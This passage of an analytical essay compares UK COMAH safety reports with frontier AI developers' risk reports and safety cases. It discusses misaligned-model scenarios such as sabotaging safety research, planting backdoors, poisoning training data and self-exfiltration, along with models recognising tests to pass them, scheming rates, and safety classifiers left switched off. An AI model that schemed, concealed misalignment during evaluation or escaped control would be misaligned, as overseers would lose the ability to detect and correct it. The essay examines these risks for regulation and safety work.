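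justified spending = value of avoiding the outcome × reduction in yearly frequency × disproportion factor × years of use

The tank and liner last 50 years. The disproportion factor is higher for the large leak because that risk is close to intolerable.

| Outcome | Value of avoiding it | Reduction in yearly frequency | Disproportion factor | Justified spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large leak into groundwater | £3,000,000 | 0.000099 | 10 | £148,500 |
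| Small leak into groundwater | £100,000 | 0.000297 | 3 | £4,455 |
| Explosion in the control room | £19,000,000 | 0.0000045 | 3 | £12,825 |
| Total | | | | £165,780 |

If a liner costs less than about £166,000, the operator has to fit it. (The explosion figure seems to contain a slip. A liner that fails one time in 100 should reduce that risk by 0.00000495, which would bring the total to about £167,000.)

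The result depends heavily on the factor of 10. If the authority had judged the large leak well below the intolerable level and used a factor of 3, the total would have been £61,830 for the same tank and liner. HSE therefore expects operators to test how sensitive the result is to the assumptions, particularly if they are using the calculation to argue against a measure.

The failure rates can be just as uncertain. Most tanks stand inside a bund, a wall or bank that holds spilled liquid. The COMAH Competent Authority has collected widely differing figures for how often bunds fail. One published guide puts the chance at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but in a survey of bunds, half failed a test with water. The authority considers the guide's range very low, and it expects any operator that uses optimistic numbers to justify them in detail. It also warns against counting the same protection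 twice. Two alarms that rely on one level sensor count as one, because if the sensor fails, neither will sound.

A figure in the safety report is only as credible as the evidence for it elsewhere in the report. An operator that claims a leak detector works 99 times in 100 should be able to point to the test records and to the procedure that ensures the tests are done.

### Recognised good practice and the two questions

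An operator normally makes a calculation like this only for measures that go beyond recognised good practice. Standards for good practice come from British, European and international standards bodies, from industry associations such as the American Petroleum Institute, and from HSE itself. *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports* (Britton, 2003) explains that an operator following such a standard does not have to justify its cost or feasibility, because the people who wrote the standard have already considered both. The operator must still show that the standard covers its circumstances.

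The competent authority expects a new site to apply all the good practice relevant to its risks, whatever a cost-benefit analysis shows. At an older site, the operator compares its equipment with current good practice and either commits to upgrading within a reasonable time or justifies the difference. An operator that justifies the difference must also look for other ways to reduce the risk, and the authority will not usually accept a lower overall level of protection. If no standard exists, the operator should check whether one for a similar process is suitable before it argues from first principles.

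Good practice also changes. When some operators exceed the accepted standard, the authority may ask others in the same business why they do not, but the best available controls do not automatically become compulsory.

For high hazards, following the standards may not be enough. Britton, who worked at HSE, sums up the rest of the argument in two questions: "What more can I do? Why am I not doing it?" The operator lists the further measures it could take against each scenario and uses the gross disproportion test to justify each one it rejects. The authority offers a template for the answers, with columns for each option's benefit and cost, the decision, and the date by which the operator will carry it out.

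The first question is easy to answer badly, because an operator that doesn't want to spend money has little reason to think of expensive options. An assessor with experience of similar sites can suggest what is missing. Without that experience, the regulator would have to rely on the operator to think of the options and report them honestly.

### How much to quantify

Many operators use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. They place each scenario in a box and concentrate on those in the corner where both are highest. A full quantified risk assessment (QRA) calculates how often each accident would happen and how much harm it would do, and adds up the results for the whole site. Britton describes full QRAs as very costly and time-consuming, and reports that some operators thought the effort out of proportion to the benefit. HSE would work from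 a matrix if the operator's estimates were cautious and its costs realistic.

The weakness of a matrix is that it is used to assess each scenario separately. Suppose a site has 20 scenarios that could each cause serious and lasting harm to the same river, and the authority regards a combined chance of 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable. Every scenario could be well below that limit while the total was above it. The authority suggests dividing the limit by the number of scenarios, which gives 5 in a million a year for each, and looking more closely at the whole site if any scenario exceeds its share.

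Woodford-Phillips and Beedle have different complaints about QRA. They write that it often relies on generic failure data that may not fit the plant, that the site's own staff may be unable to update it without specialist knowledge or software, and that its results make it hard to see where to improve safety. They prefer to calculate the frequency of each representative scenario and multiply it by the number of similar items on the site. The total is rougher, but the operator can see how it was calculated. They are consultants recommending their own method, though HSE's *Application of QRA in operational safety issues* also concluded that matrices, QRA and reliance on guidance each have strengths and weaknesses.

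The competent authority asks for deeper analysis from sites with greater hazards and from sites where the risk is closer to intolerable. It does not require every site to use the same method.

### Accidents that could kill 50 people

HSE regards the risk of a single event that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Some operators compare their risk with this benchmark using an FN curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N).

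The tank in the earlier shut-off example, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 50 people, would be within the benchmark. A site with three such tanks would exceed it, because the combined chance would be 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. Even with one tank, the margin is only a factor of two, much smaller than the tenfold errors that HSE warned of. An operator within the benchmark still has to reduce the risk until it is ALARP.

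Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, note that HSE's main policy document clearly defines limits for the risk to an individual but gives only guidance on the risk of many deaths at once. The 50-death figure is best read as a guide to judgement.

To compare itself with the benchmark, an operator has to estimate how many people could die. According to Britton, operators were reluctant to give casualty figures in the early reports because these would go on a public register. HSE asked many of them for more information anyway, since nobody can weigh a measure's cost against its benefits without knowing how many people it might save.

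### Improvement plans

An operator may find, while writing its report, that it has not yet taken all the necessary measures. Britton advised operators to fix the simple things before sending the report and to put the slower or more expensive ones in an improvement plan with a timetable. Strictly speaking, this falls short of regulation 5, which requires the operator to have taken the measures already. But if HSE had insisted on that, operators would have delayed their reports or had a reason to keep quiet about what was missing.

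Britton gives the example of a steelworks that handled carbide, which can produce an explosive gas when it gets wet. The analysis for the safety report uncovered four problems:

- Carbide could get into the floor gullies, so the company would seal them.
- Water could collect around the unloading bay and storage silo, so it would rebuild the ground to drain naturally.
- Staff had to unload lorries outdoors, which was riskier in rain or snow, so it was studying whether to rebuild the unloading hall to let lorries in.
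- Railway wagons carried snow and ice into the hall, where it melted into puddles, so it was investigating how to remove it first.

This required someone to ask systematically how water could reach the carbide, but it did not require sophisticated risk modelling. Apparently nobody had done so before, or at least nobody had acted on the answer. Britton believes that the main benefit of a safety report comes from thinking this way while preparing it. The example also shows how little a plan can bind an operator. The company committed to only two of the four changes, and the passage Britton quotes contains no dates. An improvement plan is worth little unless the authority later checks that the operator has carried it out.

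### Why the authority returned so many early reports

Britton writes that the authority initially returned up to 30% of the first reports under COMAH 1999 for more work. There were more than 350 upper tier sites at the time, so this could have meant about 100 reports. Over 100 of the sites were new to the upper tier, including whisky warehouses and steelworks as well as chemical plants.

Britton gives three main reasons why reports fell short. Many operators described their safety measures and asserted that they were sufficient, without linking them to the accidents they were meant to prevent. Others did not complete the argument that risks were ALARP, because they could not show that they had used a systematic risk assessment to choose and prioritise their measures. Reports also lacked useful detail. Operators often cited a company standard without explaining what it covered, how it worked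 or why it was relevant. HSE wanted only an outline of how the standards applied, not copies of them.

Rushton and Finch compare an operator who writes this kind of report to a bridge builder who stands with his back to the river and throws bricks over his shoulder. The bricks may be excellent and plentiful, but the inspector still cannot see a bridge.

HSE was judging the written argument, so the 30% figure does not mean that 30% of the sites were unsafe. An operator could have a safe plant and fail to explain why it was safe, and a persuasive report may describe procedures that nobody on the site follows. The operators whose reports were returned had not made the case for safety, or had not shown that they could do no more. The number of returned reports that led to new safety measures would be more informative, but Britton does not give it.

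The problem continued after the early years. In 2018 Rushton and Finch wrote that there was still much debate about what an ALARP demonstration should look like and how long it should be. A year later Woodford-Phillips and Beedle found that many reports had grown because operators added new sections whenever the regulations or the assessors' criteria changed. The same information then appeared in several places, and operators sometimes updated one copy and forgot the others. Woodford-Phillips and Beedle also noticed that the authority was increasingly asking operators for the "story" of each accident: how it would start, how it would develop, and where people would be when it happened.

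## What a frontier AI developer could demonstrate

An AI developer that had to write a safety report could draw on the kinds of documents that leading companies already publish. Their safety frameworks set out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. With each major model they also publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the results. In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) reported that 16 companies had promised a framework and four had published one.

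Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also writes a document that is much closer to a COMAH safety report. It first published a pilot on the risk of sabotage by its models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and issued its first full risk report in February 2026. While a system card covers one model at its release, a risk report compares what the company's models could do, including models that only its own staff use, with the measures meant to keep them safe. The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) is 186 pages long and describes the position on 15 July. It covers the dangers of misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

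### Accident scenarios

A model is misaligned, roughly speaking, if a reasonable person who fully understood its workings would object to them. Anthropic considers eight ways such a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It could deliberately do poor safety research, in general or on particular projects. It could hide back doors in code or poison the training data of later models. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

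These resemble the representative scenarios in a COMAH report, and a developer could describe how each might unfold. For example, it could explain how a model might come to tamper with training data, who would be able to notice, and what would happen if nobody did.

However, Anthropic's list leaves out harm that a model does through sloppy work or honest mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that most of the damage in a recent series of failures at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the three main dangers. A chemical operator could not leave out unintended harm, because an explosion is a major accident whether malice or a badly fitted valve caused it.

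Anthropic argues that its list of dangers is sufficient. Mowshowitz replies that if a company lists eight dangers and prepares for them successfully, that is little evidence that it is prepared for a ninth that nobody thought of. Chemical engineers have the same difficulty, but they can check their lists against decades of accidents at other sites.

Legislators would also have to decide how bad an outcome must be to belong in the report. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses an influential proposal that counts only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. The paper raises the questions of whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who should decide. Under COMAH, the test is whether an accident would seriously endanger people or the environment, with no minimum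 number of deaths.

### Likelihood and severity

Anthropic splits the risk of misalignment into parts. Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, appearing in so many situations that testing ought to reveal it, or context-dependent, appearing only in circumstances that the tests could miss. For each part,

risk = probability that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop

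The leaking fuel tank needed the same kind of sum, but Anthropic fills in the terms with words instead of numbers. Six of its eight claims carry most of the argument:

| Claim | Main support |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, they are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The bad behaviour seen so far served the task the model had been given, or was not systematic |
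| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, knowledge of the training process, and tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly experience, and with less confidence than claim 3 |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to stop catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | A model would have to plan at length, and monitoring would catch it at least once |
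| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | Partly claim 1 |

The other two claims are that the list of scenarios is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

The wording allows very different estimates of the remaining risk. If "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 1%, and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means that safeguards would stop 60% of the harm, the remaining risk is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4% of the harm that such a model would otherwise do. Another reader might take the same words to mean 5% and 50%, which gives 2.5%, about six times as much.

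The claims also depend on one another. If models did have strong covert capabilities, they could hide their misalignment from the tests behind claim 3 and from the monitoring behind claims 5 and 6. Anthropic acknowledges that several claims would fail if the first did. The COMAH authority would recognise the same weakness in two alarms that rely on a single sensor, because one fault can disable both.

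Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low" in the pilot and in February. It kept that rating in an April update for its Mythos Preview model, but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. In August it changed the rating to "low". It thought its arguments probably still justified "very low", but it had become less certain after the incidents it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The change was sensible, but nobody could have derived it from the formula.

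In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is at least 1 in 10 million a year. HSE's benchmark for 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year. If that benchmark falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, it becomes 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, so the limit in the sketch is 100 times stricter.

No operating record could show that a model meets such a limit. By a common statistical rule, after n years without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million accident-free years. Running thousands of copies of a model at once does not help much, because they all share the same flaws. A chemical operator can combine the known failure rates of separate parts, but misalignment cannot be broken down in this way. In their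 sketch, Buhl and colleagues argue that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause serious harm, rather than calculating the probability.

A COMAH-style report would need to estimate the severity of each scenario. The sketch needs only a severity threshold, which makes severity look easier to assess than likelihood. For an epidemic or a power cut, a developer could use estimates from people who study them. But if a model quietly corrupted safety research, the harm would depend on what later models did, so any estimate would be close to a guess.

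### Safeguards that were switched off

Developers can describe their safeguards in much more detail. Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers to stop people from getting its model's help with weapons. These are separate programs that check conversations with the model and block dangerous ones. For models it uses internally, Anthropic describes security for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), closed test environments, reviews of code changes, and automated monitoring.

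An operator also has to show that its measures work in practice, and the August report describes a case in which Anthropic's did not. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have noticed the problem by reading the logs.

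Anthropic then had a Claude model read everything that people had typed on the platforms in those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people were trying to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms. It has since changed the rating for that period to "low" and admits that other gaps of this kind are now more likely. The February argument may have been sound for every route it covered, but a regulator would want the developer to list all the routes by which anyone can reach a model, with recent evidence that the safeguards were on for each. Compiling this would be tedious, but it wouldn't require a theory of how AI models think.

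### The management system and the emergency plan

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) would serve as a first draft of a major accident prevention policy. It covers when the company writes risk reports, what goes into them, how it chooses outside reviewers and who governs the process. Feakins and colleagues recommend adding a hazard log, a running list of hazards and what the company has decided to do about each. They think developers already have most of the material, but it is spread over system cards, test results and blog posts. A log would have made it harder for Anthropic to overlook a whole group of users, provided that someone was responsible for checking which groups were missing.

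Independent review is developing quickly, although the developer still controls much of it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but did not do so in August. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed two sections anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed this review but removed nothing.

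Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some outside scrutiny, joining Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes the model produced a review that described the misalignment section as candid but included several criticisms. According to the review, one passage was more reassuring than the full record justified, and Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that would have told readers a lot about how well aligned its models are. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A COMAH operator can ask to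 keep sensitive passages from the public, but the authority sees the whole report.

The emergency plan is the weakest part of what a developer could demonstrate. Developers can show that they respond quickly once they know about a problem. When Anthropic learned in April that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work, it contained the breach within 90 minutes. But the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers.

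If an accident spreads beyond a chemical works, the operator knows to alert the local authority and the emergency services. If a thief took a model's weights, it is much less obvious whom the developer should warn or what the people warned could do, since the developer cannot switch off a stolen copy. A useful plan would at least list the people to call in government and at other AI companies, and what the developer would tell them about the model's abilities.

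### Two ideas of a safety case

The risk report belongs to a line of work that began by trying to borrow the safety case from older industries. British nuclear regulation adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. In October 2024 Buhl and colleagues proposed that AI developers write them too. They divided a safety case into four parts: the objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence for the argument, and the scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Besides showing that it had followed its own safety framework, a developer would have to explain why following the framework makes the model safe enough.

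The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took up the idea of safety cases and published sketches and templates for particular arguments. Its researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues said in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. They did not know how to word the main claim, how to quantify their confidence in an argument, or how far test results carry over to other situations.

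Safety engineers at the University of York then questioned whether these documents were safety cases in the usual sense. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) complained that AI researchers were judging a model's capabilities apart from the setting in which people use it. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon does harm only if a novice with hostile intent and the necessary materials uses it. Habli and colleagues would place the argument about the model inside a wider one about the system around it, and that inside an argument about who benefits and who bears the risk.

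One example of the York approach is a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. It must find 95% of active fires in its area, locate them to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours. Engineers can write such requirements because the system does one task. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of users with different aims, so its developer would have to choose particular uses and users to analyse. The York approach would still have helped in the case of the missing classifiers, where the weakness was in the company's arrangements with its contractors, not the model.

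Feakins and colleagues, also from York, make a more basic criticism. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they scrap the system. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who has accepted the risk that remains. Most AI safety cases start only when the developer has a finished model and wants to release it. The developer then argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, and for which a successful test flight is only part of the evidence.

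Feakins and colleagues find other departures from normal safety case practice. One published template places test results directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. Some researchers would write a separate safety case for each stage of training, although decisions at one stage affect the next. Feakins and colleagues believe an organisation's culture matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand, whereas some researchers suggest it matters only for less capable models. They conclude that if AI researchers keep the name "safety case" but drop the methods, the success of safety cases in other industries is no longer a reason to use them for AI.

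Defenders of the AI work can answer part of this. Buhl and colleagues used release as their main example but said that safety cases could also inform decisions during development, and the institute's researchers describe a case that changes as engineers work on the model. Anthropic's August report goes further. In it, the company covers unreleased models, considers whether its training methods could have produced hidden misalignment, and describes a review before staff start using a new model.

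The comparison with engines assumes knowledge that AI developers don't have. An engineer knows why a thicker fan blade is less likely to break, but nobody understands in the same way which training decisions produce a trustworthy model, so developers have little to rely on except tests. Feakins and colleagues themselves draw on existing AI safety research for evidence in their worked example, and they expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for AI. Their criticism still holds for the record of decisions, because a developer can write down why it changed the training and what it checked afterwards, even if it doesn't know whether the change made the model safer.

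### What tests can establish

The heavy reliance on tests would be less of a problem if the tests were improving faster than the models. For weapons, the evidence is fairly varied. The Mythos Preview system card reports attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, automated tests, and trials measuring how much the model improves people's work on virology protocols and on planning a biological catastrophe. Yet in the system card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that placing the model below its threshold for novel weapons was "a much less clear judgment" than before.

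Some tests have become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that it was less confident about Model 2, an internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. On Anthropic's general index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. On a test of how well models can replace the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A regulator that saw only the index would have thought the two models were almost the same.

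Users may also find abilities that the developer missed, perhaps by giving the model better tools or more time. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a margin for this, in which the developer assumes a year of improvement from better tools and prompts, plus some further training, and shows that the model would still be safe. Once the real improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. This is close to the COMAH rule that a report must cover the largest quantity of a substance likely to be present. But the margin is harder to track than tonnes of chlorine, because the developer may not know that it has been used up until someone demonstrates the new ability.

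The most troublesome problem is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its report and argues that it only partly undermines the tests. Mowshowitz thinks it undermines them much more when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters, because such a model has the strongest reason to behave well while someone is watching.

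A calculation with invented figures shows why he has a point. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model always passes the test, and a misaligned one passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose a misaligned model usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time. The same formula gives about 4.5%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. Both models could show the same average awareness of being tested across ordinary tasks. The result depends on how a misaligned model would behave, and the developer has no confirmed example to study. Researchers can deliberately train one and see whether their tests detect it, as Anthropic has done, but it may differ from a model that became misaligned by accident.

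### Standards that developers write for themselves

A chemical operator can avoid many difficult calculations by following recognised good practice. Feakins and colleagues point out that AI has no equivalent of ISO 26262, the standard carmakers use for the safety of electronic systems. Instead, each AI developer sets thresholds in its own framework and can change them.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new definition. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but Mowshowitz argues that a company should need very good reasons to relax a threshold that a model is about to cross, and should make some sacrifices to keep its commitments.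 Under a COMAH-style law, the regulator would have to approve common thresholds, or at least make each developer justify any change before relying on it.

A developer and its reviewer can disagree about whether even a fixed threshold has been crossed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If crossing that threshold had triggered a legal duty, the two could have disagreed about whether the duty applied, despite agreeing about the level of risk.

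### ALARP when nobody knows the size of the risk

Feakins and colleagues point out that if human extinction counts as infinitely severe in a risk assessment, even a negligible probability of it gives an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may go ahead once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Treating the risk as infinite does not quite work, because removing any part of an infinite risk has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. The developer would have to adopt every measure anyone could think of, including not building the model.

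Putting a finite value on extinction does not help much. HSE's 2008 figure of £1.65m for preventing a death, multiplied by 8 billion people, comes to about £13 quadrillion. If a measure cuts the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million, its benefit is about £13bn a year, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £130bn. If it cuts the chance by one in a billion, the limit is £130m. A large AI company could afford the second sum and perhaps not the first, but it could not determine by any test which limit applies. ALARP also applies only to risks that are at least tolerable to begin with, and a developer can't show that a risk is tolerable without knowing its size.

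The full cost-benefit argument therefore fails for the worst outcomes. But most COMAH decisions don't need it, and some AI decisions don't either. Anthropic already had its biological classifiers and ran them elsewhere. Some contractors needed unfiltered access to test the models, but that didn't justify switching off the blocking and logging for about 50,000 people. Keeping at least the logs would have cost little, whatever the chance that one of those people was trying to make a weapon. An inspector could conclude, without estimating the risk, that Anthropic had failed to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

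Comparisons between safety measures can also help. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut the rate of scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Nobody knows how often scheming would lead to disaster, but a developer would struggle to justify not using a method that removes nine-tenths of it at modest cost. The developer would have to show that the rate did not fall merely because models got better at recognising tests.

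Delaying a release is an expensive safety measure. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A developer writing an ALARP argument would have to consider the same step and, if it decided against it, explain why. It would probably answer that a less careful competitor would get ahead. Anthropic's report does discuss both the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier and how much risk its models add, given that other models already exist. But the gross disproportion test has no obvious place for this argument. A chemical company cannot justify keeping a leaking tank by showing that its rival's tank is worse. Legislators who want to allow this argument should say so in the law, because otherwise it could excuse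 almost anything.

### A demonstration without numbers

COMAH lets an operator describe the conditions for an accident instead of its probability, so a lack of reliable frequencies would not by itself prevent a developer from writing an acceptable report. York's engineers also accept qualitative arguments. The developer would still need to describe the conditions well enough for an assessor to check them.

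A developer can often describe how deliberate misuse would lead to harm and show what it does to prevent it. To make a biological weapon with a model's help, someone has to get access, ask in a way that the classifiers miss, receive advice good enough to overcome their lack of skill, and then obtain materials and use them. The developer can explain how it tries to block the first three steps and produce evidence for each, such as screening records, the results of attempts to defeat the classifiers, and trials with novices. An assessor could identify a missing route and ask what more the developer could do at each step. This would be much like the account of how an accident could happen that the COMAH authority now asks for.

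Safety from misalignment is harder to demonstrate because nobody knows all the conditions that could cause it. Anthropic's argument about context-dependent misalignment rests mostly on its experience that such problems have been mild so far. The final risk rating also depends on who makes the judgement. Mythos 5 found in its review that senior people at Anthropic had argued both for and against raising the risk rating from very low to low. A regulator should ask to see those arguments, since they would reveal more about the strength of the case than the final rating.

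For now, a developer could probably demonstrate that it had taken the obvious measures against misalignment and was looking for signs of it, but not that the remaining risk was small, as a chemical operator can for a tank. The regulator would have to decide whether to accept this weaker demonstration, and it would need staff who could judge how careful the developer's argument was, regardless of its length.

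## The regulator's examination, and the wait for its conclusions

An operator and its regulator usually discuss a safety report well before the operator sends it. The local inspector arranges a "pre-receipt meeting" at least six months before a five-year revision is due, according to HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, a 2015 guide for operators. The inspector and operator review changes to the site, and the inspector lists any corrections still outstanding from the last assessment or later inspections. HSE suggests the operator also write a short account of the changes and how much they matter. If the changes are extensive, the authority may examine the whole report again instead of using a shorter process.

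A company new to COMAH can ask the authority what a report should contain, and this initial advice is free. After that, the authority charges by the hour, even for reading extra information that it has asked for.

### How the assessors read the report

The assessors work from a published manual. HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* page lists nine sets of criteria, covering the description of the site, the prediction of accidents, the prevention policy and management system, mechanical engineering, electrical and control equipment, process safety, human factors, the environment, and emergency response. For reports under COMAH 1999, HSE also wrote guides to particular types of site, including warehouses where whisky matures.

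HSE's chapter on machinery, *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment*, illustrates how the examination works. The assessor marks each criterion as met, not met, not relevant, or "previously met", meaning that an earlier assessor was satisfied. One criterion concerns the design standards for vessels, pipework and other important equipment. An operator that followed a recognised standard can name it and justify any departures from it. If it wrote its own standard, it should show why that standard is relevant and how the company validated it. If it used no standard, it should show in some other way that the equipment is fit for purpose, and describe how it reviewed any novel design.

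After going through the criteria, the assessor decides how much the unmet ones weaken the overall case for safety. The assessor then recommends improvements to the report, with a timescale, and points for inspectors to check on site. The level of detail required depends on the hazard. A refinery may have to show that it has a full system for deciding which equipment to inspect and how often, but a simple chemical warehouse probably won't.

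HSE distinguishes between gaps in the report and gaps in the site's safety measures. If the report does not explain how the operator identified possible causes of a leak, such as corrosion, that may be a significant omission, which the operator may be able to fix by adding to the report. If the site has no programme for maintaining and inspecting critical equipment, that is a potential serious deficiency and could lead the authority to prohibit operation.

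An AI regulator could use much of this. Developers write most of their own standards, so an assessor could ask how a company validated the test behind its claim that a model cannot replace a weapons expert. The assessor could also distinguish gaps in the report from gaps in the safety measures, such as between a developer that forgot to describe its monitoring and one that has none. HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* describes three levels of guidance behind an assessment: general principles, criteria, and detailed technical material. An AI regulator could write the principles and criteria fairly soon, but the detailed material would take longer because at chemical sites it draws on engineering standards that have no AI equivalent yet.

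The examination is mostly of the written case. HSE's *COMAH Safety reports*, which dates from COMAH 1999, lists "prima facie evidence" as one basis for assessment, which roughly means judging the case as it appears on its face. Inspectors then check whether the site matches the description. HSE says in its 2015 guide that it tries to minimise office-based assessment so it can spend more time on site, and that it aims to first inspect the site within six to nine months of reviewing the report. An AI regulator that copied the paper examination without the visits would have accepted Anthropic's February argument about its biological classifiers, which was quite persuasive on paper.

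### Requests for more information

If a report does not satisfy the assessors, the authority can ask for more information. Regulation 5 requires the operator to help the authority gather any information it needs for its work, and the regulations do not limit the number of requests.

Some operators found this exasperating. In Focus on Enforcement's *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (2013), a government review of how regulators treat businesses, one company said it had received repeated requests for more information, including additional proof that it had minimised its risks. Others felt that inspectors were asking them to prove a negative, and that nobody could tell them when they had done enough. Another company reported that inspectors had drawn "completely different conclusions after looking at exactly the same thing".

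The review deliberately looked for problems, and the companies had an interest in a lighter regime. The companies also praised most inspectors for their knowledge and professionalism. Still, the complaint about proving a negative should worry anyone planning to regulate AI, because no developer can prove that a model has no hidden misalignment, and an assessor could always reasonably ask for another test. An AI regulator would need to decide in advance what evidence would be enough.

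Operators can challenge the authority's decisions. Under the 2015 guide, they go first to the inspector, then to the inspector's line manager, then to a manager from another region, and finally to an independent panel. Two years earlier, companies had told the review that they rarely challenged decisions because they doubted that a regulator would overrule its own staff, feared damaging the relationship, and expected to pay for the extra hours. Large AI companies would probably challenge decisions more often.

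### The targets and the law

Under regulation 22 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the authority must reply "within a reasonable period of time". HSE's guide gives 12 months from receipt for a new report and four to six months for a revised one, depending on how much has changed. The authority set these performance standards for itself, so missing one does not automatically break the law.

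A delay of a few months in the authority's reply has little effect on a site that is already running, because the site can keep operating while the authority reads its revised report. A company with a new site has to wait for the reply before it can start, even if the authority has missed its target.

Under regulation 9(7) of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the operator of a new upper tier site must not start construction, start operation, or make modifications that change its inventory of dangerous substances "until it has received" the authority's conclusions. The regulation does not require those conclusions to be favourable.

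Suppose the authority's letter lists five weaknesses in the argument for a new chlorine store and gives the company six months to correct them. The company may start building the next day and still comply with regulation 9(7). If the store lacks a necessary measure, however, the company is in breach of its other duties, and the authority can serve a notice or prosecute.

Regulation 22 lets the authority either communicate its conclusions or, if necessary, prohibit operation of all or part of the site under regulation 23. The authority cannot reject the report. The prohibition covers starting or continuing to operate, with no mention of construction, but few companies would finish a plant they could not operate.

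In practice, an authority with doubts about a new site can delay it for some time without prohibiting it, because the company cannot begin until the authority has finished asking questions and sent its conclusions. The law limits this delay only by requiring the authority to reply within a reasonable period.

### Who has to wait

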